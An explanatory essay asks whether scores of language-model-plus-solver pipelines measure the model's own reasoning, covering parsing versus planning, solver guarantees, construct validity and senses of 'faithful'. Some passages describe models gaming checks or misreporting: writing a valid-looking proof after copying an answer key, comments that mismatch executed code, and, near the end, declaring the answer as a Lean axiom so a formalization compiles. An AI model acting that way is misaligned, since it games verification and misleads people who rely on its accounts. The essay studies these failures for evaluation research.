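# Does a language model's score with an external solver measure its own reasoning?

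## How a language model and a solver share a reasoning problem

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Researchers use such models on problems that take several steps of inference, such as arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles, and questions about whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The model usually writes out its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In a second approach, the model writes a formalization, which states the problem in a formal language such as first-order logic, and a conventional program, the external solver, searches for the answer. The model and solver together are called a solver pipeline. Pipelines have scored well on tests of reasoning, but critics object that these scores are no evidence of how well the model itself reasons. Judging that objection requires knowing exactly what work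 the model does and what work the solver does.

### Parsing, planning and execution

*SATLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides problem solving into parsing, planning and execution. Parsing turns the text into a representation of the facts and the question. Planning chooses the steps that lead from the facts to an answer. Execution carries out those steps.

Parsing, planning and execution can each fail separately, and Ye and colleagues give an example of each. One problem asks for the combined price of a 22-dollar wallet and a purse that costs 3 dollars less than four times as much. The model set up the calculation correctly but worked out 22 × 4 − 3 as 87 instead of 85, which is an execution error. In a problem about french fries, the model lost a sign while rearranging an equation to isolate the unknown. Ye and colleagues count this algebra slip as a planning error because the rearrangement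 decides which calculations come next. In a third problem, someone rings a small bell four times more than a third as often as a big one. The model wrote four thirds where the text meant a third of the big bell's rings plus four, so it made a parsing error before any solving began.

A small puzzle shows the parts at work. Dana, Eli and Fay take three slots, one each. Dana is before Eli. Fay is neither first nor last. In what order do they go? With D, E and F standing for the slot numbers, a formalization looks like this:

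- D, E and F are each 1, 2 or 3, and no two are equal
- D < E
- F ≠ 1
- F ≠ 3

Writing those four lines is parsing, and the rest of the work is search. Three people can fill three slots in six orders. The line D < E rules out the three orders in which Eli precedes Dana, leaving Dana-Eli-Fay, Dana-Fay-Eli and Fay-Dana-Eli. F ≠ 1 rules out the last of these and F ≠ 3 rules out the first, which leaves only Dana-Fay-Eli.

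A real solver would usually deduce the answer without listing all the orders. F can only be 2, so D and E must take 1 and 3, and D < E means D is 1 and E is 3. Harder puzzles require the solver to guess, follow the guess until it reaches a contradiction, and back up. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) measures a puzzle's difficulty partly by the number of these contradictions, or conflicts, in a solver called Z3. It also uses the number of candidate solutions, which is (N!)^M for N houses with M attributes each. The slot puzzle has 6 candidates, and a grid of six houses and six attributes has about 1.4 × 10^17.

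### Who does which part

In direct reasoning, the model solves the whole puzzle itself. Its chain of thought might be "Fay has to be second, Dana is before Eli, so Dana is first". This one line combines parsing, planning and execution, so we can't tell from a wrong answer alone which of them failed.

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested program-aided prompting in *PAL*. The model writes its steps as Python code, and the Python interpreter runs them. If someone has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each, the model writes one line that multiplies and another that subtracts, and the interpreter calculates the result. When the researchers replaced a number in each of a set of school word problems with a random one of up to seven digits, accuracy with a chain of thought fell from 65.6% to the low twenties, while accuracy with programs fell from 72% to about 61%. They also compared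 25 chains of thought written for the small numbers with those written for the large ones. In 16 cases the wording was nearly identical, which showed that the model had kept the same plan but got the arithmetic wrong.

For the slot puzzle, a program of this kind might set Fay to 2, collect the remaining slots, and give Dana the smaller and Eli the larger. The interpreter would run it without a slip, but the decision to start with Fay came from the model. (A model could instead write a loop that tries all six orders and keeps those that pass. The interpreter would then be doing the searching, so the choice of Python does not by itself settle who plans.)

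In a pure solver pipeline, the model writes only the constraints, in the order the text gives them, and the solver plans and executes the reasoning. Some systems with the same label are mixed. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes a translation stage followed by a problem-solving stage, but Ye and colleagues point out that the translation includes planning. For example, a story might say that Gabrielle has a daughter, Dorothy, and Dorothy has a son, Vincent. The model splits the question of how Vincent is related to Gabrielle into two smaller ones linked through Dorothy, and the external engine then applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson. For household-robot tasks, the same system hands a goal to a planning program, which chooses the steps, so the model's share of the work can differ from task to task within one system.

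In the remaining arrangement, a simulated solver, the model writes the formalization and then works through it in text, with no outside program. Ye and colleagues had a model do this in one variant of their system to find out how much the real solver contributed. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups such methods with prompting techniques rather than solver-based ones. Another survey, *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes an intermediate case, Chain of Code, which uses a real interpreter for code that will run and has the model imitate one for the rest.

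| Arrangement | Parsing | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reasoning | model | model | model |
| Program-aided prompting | model | model | interpreter |
| Solver pipeline | model | solver | solver |
| Simulated solver | model, first stage | model, second stage | model, second stage |

The model's own reasoning here means whatever parsing, planning and execution it does itself, whether or not it writes them out. In a pure pipeline the model only parses, but parsing can involve more than transcription. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the model has to recognise that "animals" refers to the chickens and the cows together before it can write a correct equation, and a solver would not do that for it.

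### What a solver returns, and what it guarantees

A solver's response is often more informative than a bare answer. Ye and colleagues distinguish four outcomes, and the slot puzzle can produce each of them:

- **An answer.** From the four lines above, the solver returns Dana, Fay, Eli.
- **A contradiction.** If the model adds a mistaken line that puts Eli first, no slot is left for Dana before him, and the solver reports that nothing satisfies the constraints.
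- **Several answers.** If the model forgets F ≠ 3, two orders fit and the solver reports an ambiguity.
- **An error.** A line with a syntax error will not run, and a very hard problem may exhaust the time limit.

A solver can detect contradictions and ambiguities in the parsed problem, but a Python interpreter cannot. These often mean that the parsing went wrong, so the system can then decline to answer.

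To answer a yes-or-no question, a solver runs two checks. In *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026), the solver adds the statement in question to the premises and tests for a contradiction, then does the same with the statement's negation. In the slot puzzle, adding "Eli is not last" produces a contradiction, so Eli is last. If neither addition produces a contradiction, the premises don't settle the question. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses the theorem prover Prover9, which accordingly returns True, False or Uncertain, or an error when the syntax is bad.

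Solvers of this kind are sound, meaning that any solution they return satisfies the formulas they received. Ye and colleagues note that the answer is provably right if the formalization matches the problem, and Olausson and colleagues likewise state the guarantee relative to the formal representation. The guarantee does not cover the translation from the original text. If the model reverses one sign and writes E < D, the solver returns a single answer, Eli, Fay, Dana, without any warning. That answer is provably correct for the constraints but wrong for the puzzle. The same thing happened in the misread bell problem, where someone rings the two bells 52 times in all. The model's equations have exactly one solution, about 22.3 rings of the big bell, but the intended reading gives 36.

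Error messages therefore help a model write formalizations that run, but not necessarily ones that are more likely to be right. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *LOGIC-LM*, sent error messages back to the model so that it could revise its formalization. With GPT-4, on a set of expert-written logic problems, the share of formalizations that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, while accuracy among those that ran slipped from 80.4% to 79.9%.

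A system's score also depends on how it handles errors. In the main results from Pan and colleagues, which leave out the repair step, the model answered by chain of thought whenever a formalization would not run. Only 32.6% of GPT-4's formalizations ran on AR-LSAT, a set of analytical puzzles from the American law school admission test, so roughly two thirds of the answers behind the pipeline's score there came from chain of thought.

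### Fully specified problems

If the words "nor last" are removed from the puzzle, Fay is merely not first. Dana-Eli-Fay and Dana-Fay-Eli then both satisfy the premises, and neither a solver nor a careful person can choose between them. A problem is fully specified when its stated premises settle the answer without added background knowledge, so the shortened puzzle is not fully specified. Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026) define this distinction formally for yes-or-no questions in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*. In a deductive problem, the premises entail either the statement or its negation. If they entail neither, the problem is underdetermined, and someone has to supply further premises before logic can decide it. Pipelines rest on the assumption that no further premises will be needed, which in their view "goes widely unacknowledged".

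Whether a problem is fully specified depends on the question as well as the premises. In the weakened puzzle, Dana comes first in both orders that remain possible, so the premises determine who goes first but not who goes last.

Makers of test sets ensure this property in different ways. Lin and colleagues start from a completed grid and generate every clue that is true of it. They then try removing clues at random, using a solver to check that the original grid is still the only solution, until no more clues can be removed. The slot puzzle already has no unnecessary clues, since dropping any one of D < E, F ≠ 1 and F ≠ 3 would allow a second order. For *FOLIO*, Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) had annotators look for commonsense facts that a proof needed but the text left out, and add them as premises. One such fact is that if one place is inside a second, and the second is inside a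 third, then the first is also inside the third.

### Where solver pipelines came from

Logic solvers are decades older than language models, but they accept only symbolic input, which for most purposes nobody was available to write until language models could. In 2023, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, SatLM, Logic-LM and LINC established the pipeline in which a model writes the input and a solver works out the answer. Lyu and colleagues (Faithful Chain-of-Thought) mainly wanted an explanation that really produced the answer. The other three groups wanted to address models' weakness at complex deductions. Ye and colleagues (SatLM) traced this weakness mainly to planning, while Pan and colleagues (Logic-LM) stressed that a model's conclusion sometimes did not follow from its own chain of thought. When Olausson and colleagues (LINC) gave GPT-3.5 synthetic logic problems, its chains of thought did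 no better than chance once a proof needed more than one step. Models have changed a great deal since. In early 2025, Lin and colleagues measured 81.0% on their puzzles for o1 and 78.7% for DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to write a long reasoning trace before the visible answer. The best model without such training scored 36.2%. Researchers still went on building pipelines. In *Logic.py* (2025), a constraint solver raised the score of Llama 3.1 70B, an older model without such training, from 24.9% to 91.4% on the same puzzles.

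### The standard test sets

Six test sets recur in the experiments on this subject.

- **GSM8K** consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, like the one about the bagels.
- **PrOntoQA** consists of synthetic chains of simple rules, often with invented words; an example in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) begins from the premise that every dumpus is not red.
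- **ProofWriter**, from *ProofWriter* (2020), gives synthetic facts and rules in plain English with a statement to prove or disprove, in up to five steps in the versions used here.
- **FOLIO** has 1,430 conclusions to judge against premises, which experts wrote in natural English and paired with first-order logic.
- **CLUTRR** asks how two people in a short story are related.
- **ZebraLogic** has 1,000 logic grid puzzles, from two houses with two attributes up to six with six.

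Results on two of these datasets, CLUTRR and ProofWriter, need some care to compare. CLUTRR's stories do not state the rules of kinship, so a solver can solve the problems only if the experimenter supplies those rules, as both Lyu and colleagues and Ye and colleagues did. Ye and colleagues used the closed-world version of ProofWriter, in which a statement counts as false if the premises do not prove it. Pan and colleagues and Olausson and colleagues used the open-world version, in which the same statement may be "unknown", so a system chooses among three answers instead of two.

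## Whether a pipeline's score says anything about the model's own reasoning

Critics of solver pipelines give the credit for the score to the solver. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The external solver does the planning and the execution.
2. Reasoning consists of planning and execution.
3. Therefore the pipeline's score does not measure the model's reasoning.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold, but Premise 1 is true of only some published scores, and Premise 2 leaves out parsing, which can take a lot of thought. There is also some confusion about what the critics claimed.

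### Improving, measuring and mattering

The argument is usually traced to Xu, Fei and colleagues (2024), who wrote in *Faithful Logical Reasoning via Symbolic Chain-of-Thought* that "merely utilizing LLMs as translators does not inherently enhance their logical reasoning capabilities". They were introducing a method in which the model both translates and solves the problem, and their sentence is about improving a model. Attaching a theorem prover to GPT-4 doesn't improve GPT-4's own reasoning ability, but neither does their method, which consists of prompts and involves no training. At most, they could claim that their method gets more out of abilities the model already has.

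Cotnareanu and colleagues later summarised the same work as arguing that external solvers are "not relevant to the LLM's actual reasoning capacity". This is a different claim, and it is ambiguous. It could mean that the score does not measure the model's reasoning, that the solver does not improve the model's reasoning, or that pipelines do not matter to anyone who cares about reasoning.

An eye test measures eyesight without improving it. Similarly, a pipeline that does not improve a model's own reasoning could still measure it. An eye test taken with glasses on is a poor measure of unaided eyesight, but it is the right test for deciding whether someone who always wears glasses may drive. A pipeline's score can likewise matter even if it does not measure the model's own reasoning.

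Most of Xu and colleagues' reasons for avoiding external solvers are practical and have little to do with measurement. A solver rejects any formula with a syntax error, but a model can still work with it. By their count, the model could work with every formalization, 67.4 percentage points more than the Logic-LM pipeline could on the law-school puzzles. They also objected that a solver can use only the information that the translation kept. Among the FOLIO problems that the solver wrongly labelled "unknown", they blamed omitted details for 40.7% and mistranslations for 14.8%. Finally, they preferred explanations in ordinary language to a prover's output.

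One of their examples shows both the appeal and the risk of this flexibility. Harry reads *Walden*, people who read books gain knowledge, and people who gain knowledge become smarter. The formalization omitted the fact that Harry is a person, which both rules require, so Prover9 returned "uncertain", the correct answer for the formulas it received. The model skipped this condition and concluded that Harry is smarter, which was the expected answer. Skipping the condition was harmless here, but in a different problem it would be a logical error.

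Their remaining reason is more relevant to measurement. When they replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, average accuracy on three sets of logic problems rose by 24.3 points with their method and by 19.9 with Logic-LM. They inferred that a pipeline's reasoning is "capped by external solvers". The numbers support this only weakly, because ordinary chain of thought, which has no solver to cap it, rose by only 21.1 points. Also, a sound solver with correct formalizations and enough time will answer every fully specified problem correctly, so the translation is what limits accuracy on such problems. But the inference is partly right, because if GPT-4 is better at deduction than GPT-3.5, that improvement can raise a pure pipeline's score only through better formalizations.

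### What the score depends on

A short formula makes premise 1 exact. Take a set of fully specified problems and a sound solver that always finishes in time. Let f be the chance that the model writes a correct formalization, and g the chance that the system still gives the right answer when the formalization is wrong. Then

score = f + (1 − f)g

With f = 0.7 and g = 0.4, the score is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. This calculation does not include the model's skill at solving, so two models with these values of f and g would both score 82%, even if one could solve every problem unaided and the other could solve none.

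A wrong formalization can still give the right answer. Sometimes the mistake doesn't affect the answer. If the model leaves F ≠ 3 out of the slot puzzle, for example, the solver can still prove that Dana comes first. On true-or-false questions, a faulty formalization will often give the right answer by luck. The score also depends on how the evaluation handles formalizations that fail to run. If f is 0.7 and every wrong formalization fails to run, the score is 0.70 when the system then gives no answer and 0.80 when it guesses among three options. So nobody can recover f from the score alone, since a score of 0.82 is compatible with f = 0.7 and g = 0.4 and also with f = 0.82 and g = 0.

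When a system falls back on chain of thought, as Logic-LM did on most of the law-school puzzles, g depends on how well the model reasons directly. The model's own solving skill then affects the score, so premise 1 is false for that score. The premise can also fail less visibly, when a reasoning model works out the answer in its trace before writing any constraints.

Even f is not a fixed property of a model, because it depends on the language the solver requires. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, gave four models the same problems with three different solvers: Z3, Prover9 and a rule engine called Pyke. They allowed no repairs and no guessing, so a formalization that would not run counted as a failure. These are the results for two of the models on the open-world version of ProofWriter, with the share of formalizations that ran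 in brackets:

| Model | Z3 | Prover9 | Pyke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2% (75.0%) | 95.7% (97.3%) | 79.2% (99.8%) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 91.0% (93.0%) | 62.5% (86.8%) | 36.7% (49.3%) |

Gemini looks like the better reasoner with Z3, where it scores 17 points higher than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o leads by 33 points with Prover9. The two models also failed in different ways. When GPT-4o's Z3 code ran, it gave the right answer about 99% of the time, so nearly all its failures with Z3 were formulas that the solver did not accept. Gemini's Prover9 formulas usually ran, but only about 72% of the ones that ran gave the right answer.

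A model can lose most of its score through a small syntax error that isn't a failure of reasoning. When Lam and colleagues tried to rerun the SatLM pipeline on ProofWriter, the share of formalizations that ran fell from 99% to 20% because GPT-3.5 kept leaving out a closing bracket. They made an exception for this error in their main experiment.

Solving skill is absent from the formula, but the score could still predict it if models that formalize well also tend to solve well. The reversal between Z3 and Prover9 is evidence against this. If changing the solver can change which of two models scores higher, the score is at best a rough guide to any ability the models have independently of the solver.

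### Is writing the constraints a kind of reasoning?

Premise 2 has reasonable support. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define a reasoning task as one that requires planning the steps and then executing them. Xu and colleagues drew a similar distinction in their error analysis, where a model has to find the right path and take valid steps along it. Neither account includes working out what the problem is.

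For some problems this omission matters little. In a ProofWriter problem, "red things are round" becomes "if x is red then x is round." The model has to keep its names consistent and get the direction of the rule right, but the task is mostly transcription.

Suppose the task is to decide, from a list of students and the exams each is taking, whether three sessions are enough to avoid clashes. A good formalization gives each exam a variable with the value 1, 2 or 3, and adds a constraint for every two exams that share a student. The text doesn't mention pairs of exams, so whoever writes the constraints has to notice that students matter only through the clashes they create, and that a second student with the same two exams adds no new constraint. Most people would call that reasoning, and no solver would do it for them. If a model can do this reliably, its score is evidence of an ability that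 premise 2 excludes by definition.

Recognising that a problem suits a solver is another skill. The essay *Tools Are All You Need* (2024) calls for prompts that teach models to recognise many kinds of reasoning problem and their implicit constraints. Pipeline experiments usually don't test this skill, because the experimenter has already chosen the solver and prompts the model to write formulas in the solver's language.

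So the conclusion should be narrower than the critics'. A pure pipeline's score gives some evidence about the model's parsing, but it doesn't measure the model's planning or execution. How much we can infer about reasoning from the evidence on parsing varies with the problems.

The same essay also defends a more radical position, that the combined system is what should be judged. It holds that a language model with reasoning tools is sufficient for true artificial intelligence. In the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms, the model does the fast, intuitive thinking and the tools do the slow, deliberate thinking. Someone choosing software to timetable exams has good reason to judge the combined system, since they will use the software with its solver. This answers the objection that pipelines do not matter, but not the objection that their scores fail to measure the model's own reasoning.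 A score for the combined system can't be used to predict how the model will do on an argument about a contract or a diagnosis, where there may be nothing suitable to give a solver.

### Calculators, programs and proof checkers

A calculator does the arithmetic, but the model still has to decide what to calculate, so a score with a calculator can still be good evidence of planning. Exams that don't allow calculators sometimes limit the role of arithmetic too. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that the numbers in such exams, including the American mathematics competition AIME, are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Success on AIME therefore doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

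A SAT solver takes over far more of the work. It searches for a way to assign true or false to each statement so that every constraint is satisfied. Its programmers chose the search method in advance, so the model contributes nothing to it.

A program the model writes that contains the search procedure is harder to classify. The interpreter executes the search, but the model wrote the method. How much planning this shows depends on the method. A loop that tries every order of the slot puzzle takes very little planning, but a large grid puzzle would require code that discards hopeless branches early. Even then, the model may be reproducing a standard routine from its training data. The same doubt applies to a solution written in prose, so it is no special reason to distrust programs.

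A solver finds the answer to a question, whereas a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof that someone has already found. Lean, for example, checks that every step of a proof follows from what came before. The two kinds of tool are easy to confuse because both use formal logic and give a guarantee. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, would be just as much the model's own work if a checker had verified every line.

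A checker can still raise a score, because it lets a system discard its failures. If a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one valid proof in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The model did find each accepted proof, but "solves 88% of problems" would misdescribe what it does in a single attempt. Two other complications with solvers also apply to checkers. Lean has commands that search for parts of a proof automatically, so some of the planning may not be the model's. And the checker verifies only the proof of the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement means the same as the original theorem.

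### The opposite complaint: "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025 a dispute broke out over a test with the reverse design. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models without tools on puzzles that could be made steadily larger. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the model has to move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The model wrote out its moves and a simulator checked each one.

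As the puzzles grew, the accuracy of o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined and then collapsed to nearly zero. Near the collapse, the models began to write shorter reasoning traces, even though they had room for longer ones. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded that these models lacked general reasoning ability beyond a certain level of complexity.

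Critics replied that the experiment had measured how long a list the models could write without a mistake. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by Claude Opus, calculated that a model limited to 64,000 tokens (the word pieces that make up its output) would reach that limit at 12 or 13 disks. The collapse came with fewer disks than that, which he attributed to models cutting their answers short. One had written that it would stop to avoid making the list too long. He also showed that River Crossing, another of the puzzles, had no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three, so the models had lost points for not solving impossible puzzles. When he asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, they nearly always succeeded, although he ran only a few trials.

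In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the largest Hanoi puzzles, and defended the rest. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any limit on length. The models failed River Crossing at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The paper compared models with tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands. It said that tools raise scores but that using them "does not improve their reasoning". But that is again a claim about improving reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues needed to defend a choice about what to measure. They also made a better argument, which is that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one may show only recall.

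Later experiments partly supported both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the need for a long answer. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so the output limit did not fully explain the failures. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the same model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the length of a solution is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to find.

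Sinha and colleagues tried to isolate execution with a task that required no planning or knowledge from training. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right, but without a chain of thought, even the best open model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. Reasoning models lasted much longer, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps in a single turn. The researchers concluded that people had mistaken failures of execution on long puzzles for an inability to reason.

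Simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 255 moves of an eight-disk puzzle right is p^255. That is about 8% when p is 0.99 and about 77% when p is 0.999. A tiny difference in reliability would look like the difference between collapse and competence. (Real errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues found that models without a reasoning trace made more mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in view.)

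The issue remains with newer models. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models the terms found so far in a hidden formula, along with 32 rows of data, and asked them to identify the next term from 220 possibilities. The model must work out what the known terms contribute to each row and cancel it, so the calculation grows with each known term. With 127 known terms and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 each got 3 of 100 problems right. When they could write and run code, they got 50 and 49 out of 50.

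A follow-up with two smaller models helps explain the gap. After a model had solved one step by running a program, Koplow and colleagues kept the program and its output in the model's context, switched off code execution and asked for the next step. Accuracy fell to chance, and three opportunities to revise the answer did not raise it. The models could not carry out a working method themselves even when they had it, which fits the earlier finding that giving models the Hanoi algorithm did not help.

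The disagreement here is more about the meaning of "reasoning" than about the facts. Shojaee and colleagues count accurate execution as part of reasoning, and by that standard the collapse is a real failure of reasoning. Lawsen regards writing out the moves as closer to typing, so he accepts a correct program as enough. His position doesn't extend to solver pipelines, because the Hanoi program contains the method for solving the puzzle and a list of constraints does not. Someone who thinks reasoning is mainly planning can therefore consistently give the model credit for the program and none for the solver's answer. Anyone who defends a pure pipeline as a test of reasoning has to argue that parsing the problem counts as reasoning.

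### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this kind of problem long before language models, when they tried to test for things like personality that can't be observed directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies their term "construct", a theoretical quantity that can't be measured the way height can, to a model's capabilities. A test has construct validity to the extent that its score is evidence for claims about the construct. By this definition, a score's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. An 82% pipeline score may be excellent evidence that a model and Z3 can together handle a type of puzzle, but very poor evidence that the model can deduce anything alone.

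Many benchmarks are vague about what their scores measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, about a fifth of which tested reasoning. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Two of the review's recommendations apply directly to pipelines. The first is that evaluators should measure each component of an ability separately, which here means parsing, planning and execution. The second is that they should also test incidental skills separately, such as producing a required format, so that those skills don't distort the main result. GPT-3.5's missing bracket is an example of such a distortion.

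Correlations between tests are another kind of evidence. Scores on two tests of the same construct should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and they should correlate less strongly with scores on tests of other things (discriminant validity). To check whether pipeline scores predict solving skill, researchers could test many models with and without the solver and see whether the rankings match.

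A correlation between pipeline scores and unaided reasoning would not by itself show that the pipeline measures reasoning, however. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings on capability tests often agreed as closely across categories, such as reasoning and knowledge, as within them. In some cases, rankings agreed more closely between tests that shared a format, such as multiple choice, than between tests that shared a subject. Rankings on one test of social bias were closer to those on the reasoning tests than to those on the other bias tests. If models that are good at one thing tend to be good at most things, pipeline scores will probably correlate with unaided reasoning, but so will scores on a test of general knowledge. To show that a pipeline measures reasoning in particular, its scores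 would have to correlate with unaided reasoning more strongly than scores on tests of other abilities do.

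## Four meanings of "faithful" reasoning

Lyu and colleagues hand the solving to an external program, Xu and colleagues leave it to the model, and both groups put the word "faithful" in their title. Both can be right, because they use the word differently. It has at least four senses in this literature, and each can be applied to the slot puzzle, where Dana is before Eli and Fay is neither first nor last:

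- **Computed answer.** A program computes the answer from what the model wrote. If the model writes the four constraints and Z3 returns Dana, Fay, Eli, the answer is faithful to the constraints.
- **Accurate translation.** The formalization means the same as the problem. D < E is a faithful version of "Dana is before Eli", and E < D is not.
- **True account.** The written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. "Fay has to be second, Dana is before Eli, so Dana is first" is faithful if the model really found the order that way, and unfaithful if it remembered the solution.
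- **Valid steps.** Each written step follows from the clues and the earlier steps. "Fay is neither first nor last, so Fay is second" passes, because there are only three slots.

Lyu and colleagues take their definition from interpretability research, where a faithful explanation accurately represents the process behind a model's prediction. That is the true-account sense, but their system guarantees a computed answer instead. They were reacting to chains of thought whose answers did not follow from their steps. In one arithmetic problem, the model answered 0, a number that its chain never mentioned. Pan and colleagues had the same complaint, and they promise faithfulness only "as long as the problem formulation is correct", so their guarantee depends on the model translating the problem accurately.

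Xu and colleagues use "faithful" to describe the quality of the argument. Among responses with correct answers, they call those with logical reasoning faithful and those with flawed reasoning unfaithful. Five graduate students judged responses to FOLIO problems by majority vote. They found flawed reasoning in 6% of the correct answers from ordinary chain of thought, 2% of those from the new method without its verifier, and none of those from the new method with the verifier. The students could judge only the text, so we can't tell from these figures how the model reached its answers. A strict judge might also have called the reasoning in the *Walden* example flawed, because the model applied a rule about persons without a premise that Harry is a person.

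Other writers mix these meanings. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) defines a faithful system as one whose "underlying computations mirror standard definitions of logical validity", which requires both valid steps and a true account of the system's computation. *Faithful Logical Reasoning via Symbolic Chain-of-Thought (SymbCoT)* (2024), the project page for Xu and colleagues' method, uses "faithfulness" for the check on the translation and "validity" for the check on the steps, but then calls the resulting chains "logically faithful". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) discusses Lyu and colleagues' method and Xu and colleagues' method under one heading, faithfulness, so a reader could easily conclude that they are competing ways to achieve the same property.

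### How the senses come apart

If the model reverses a clue and writes E < D, as in the earlier example, the pipeline still computes its answer by valid steps, but the translation is inaccurate.

Now suppose that nobody uses a solver and the prompt includes the answer key. The model takes the order from the key and then writes: "Fay is neither first nor last, so Fay is second. Dana is before Eli, so Dana is first and Eli is third." Every step is valid, but the proof is not a true account of how the model got the answer, because the model had the answer before it wrote the proof.

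An accurate account can also describe bad reasoning. A model might write, "Dana is before Eli, so Dana is first. Fay is not last, so Fay is second." The first step is invalid, because that clue alone allows Fay to come before both of them. The answer is still correct, and the text may be an exact record of how the model reached it.

Finally, a model can correctly derive the order Dana, Fay, Eli and then give a different order as its final answer. This can happen in plain text because nothing forces the last line to agree with the lines above it. An external solver removes this kind of failure.

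### What an external solver guarantees

A sound solver guarantees that the answer is computed from the formalization and that every step from there is valid. It does not guarantee that the formalization translates the problem accurately, as the reversed clue shows. It also does not guarantee a true account of the model's reasoning, because its input doesn't include how the model arrived at the formalization.

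Defenders of pipelines can rightly say that the solver gives a true account of the system's computation from φ onwards, since running φ is what produced the answer. Lyu and colleagues claim no more than this, and they describe the translation stage as "still opaque". But the dispute over pipeline scores is about the model, which had finished its computation once it had written φ. The solver would return the same output whether the model had only translated the puzzle, had solved it first in its reasoning trace, or had even written a program that only prints the answer it found there.

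The guarantee can also cover less of the chain than it seems to. Lyu and colleagues have the model write English comments between the lines of code to help readers who cannot program. The interpreter ignores these comments, and nothing in the main experiments forced them to match the code, so a person who reads only the comments could get a description of a different calculation from the one that ran.

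The model can also put false facts into the chain. One question in Lyu and colleagues' experiments was whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. The model wrote in its chain that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India, and the program still derived the expected answer, "true". Crowd workers who checked the chains behind correct answers judged over 90% fully correct on arithmetic word problems, but only 66.7% on the dataset of general-knowledge questions that included this one. Lucky answers are common in that dataset because its questions are yes-or-no.

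Errors can also enter after the solver has finished. For some problems, Pan and colleagues need to turn an output such as "convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3" into the sentence "the convertible is the oldest", and a language model may do this. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) therefore treats the faithfulness of the formalization, of the solver's verdict and of the final wording as separate properties. Some solvers issue a certificate that an independent program can check, but it covers only the verdict.

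Huang and Deng count a formalization as faithful if it leads to the same verdict as the intended one. This is a weaker requirement than having the same meaning. For example, the slot puzzle without F ≠ 3 still leads to the same verdict when the question is who goes first. An evaluator who infers accurate translation from correct answers is using this weaker standard.

### Why a formalization that compiles can still be wrong

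To prove something about a word problem in the proof checker Lean 4, a model declares the premises as axioms, states the conclusion as a theorem and writes a proof. The code compiles if it is well formed and every step of the proof follows, but Lean cannot check whether the axioms came from the problem. For the slot puzzle, a model could declare the order Dana, Fay, Eli as an axiom and then prove the theorem in one line by citing it.

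Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, list the ways a translation can go wrong and still compile. A model can write "P and Q" for "if P then Q", reverse an implication, drop a premise or invent one. It can also write axioms that contradict each other, from which any statement follows. A constraint solver searching for an order would report such a contradiction. In Lean, a proof that Dana is first and a proof that she is not would both compile.

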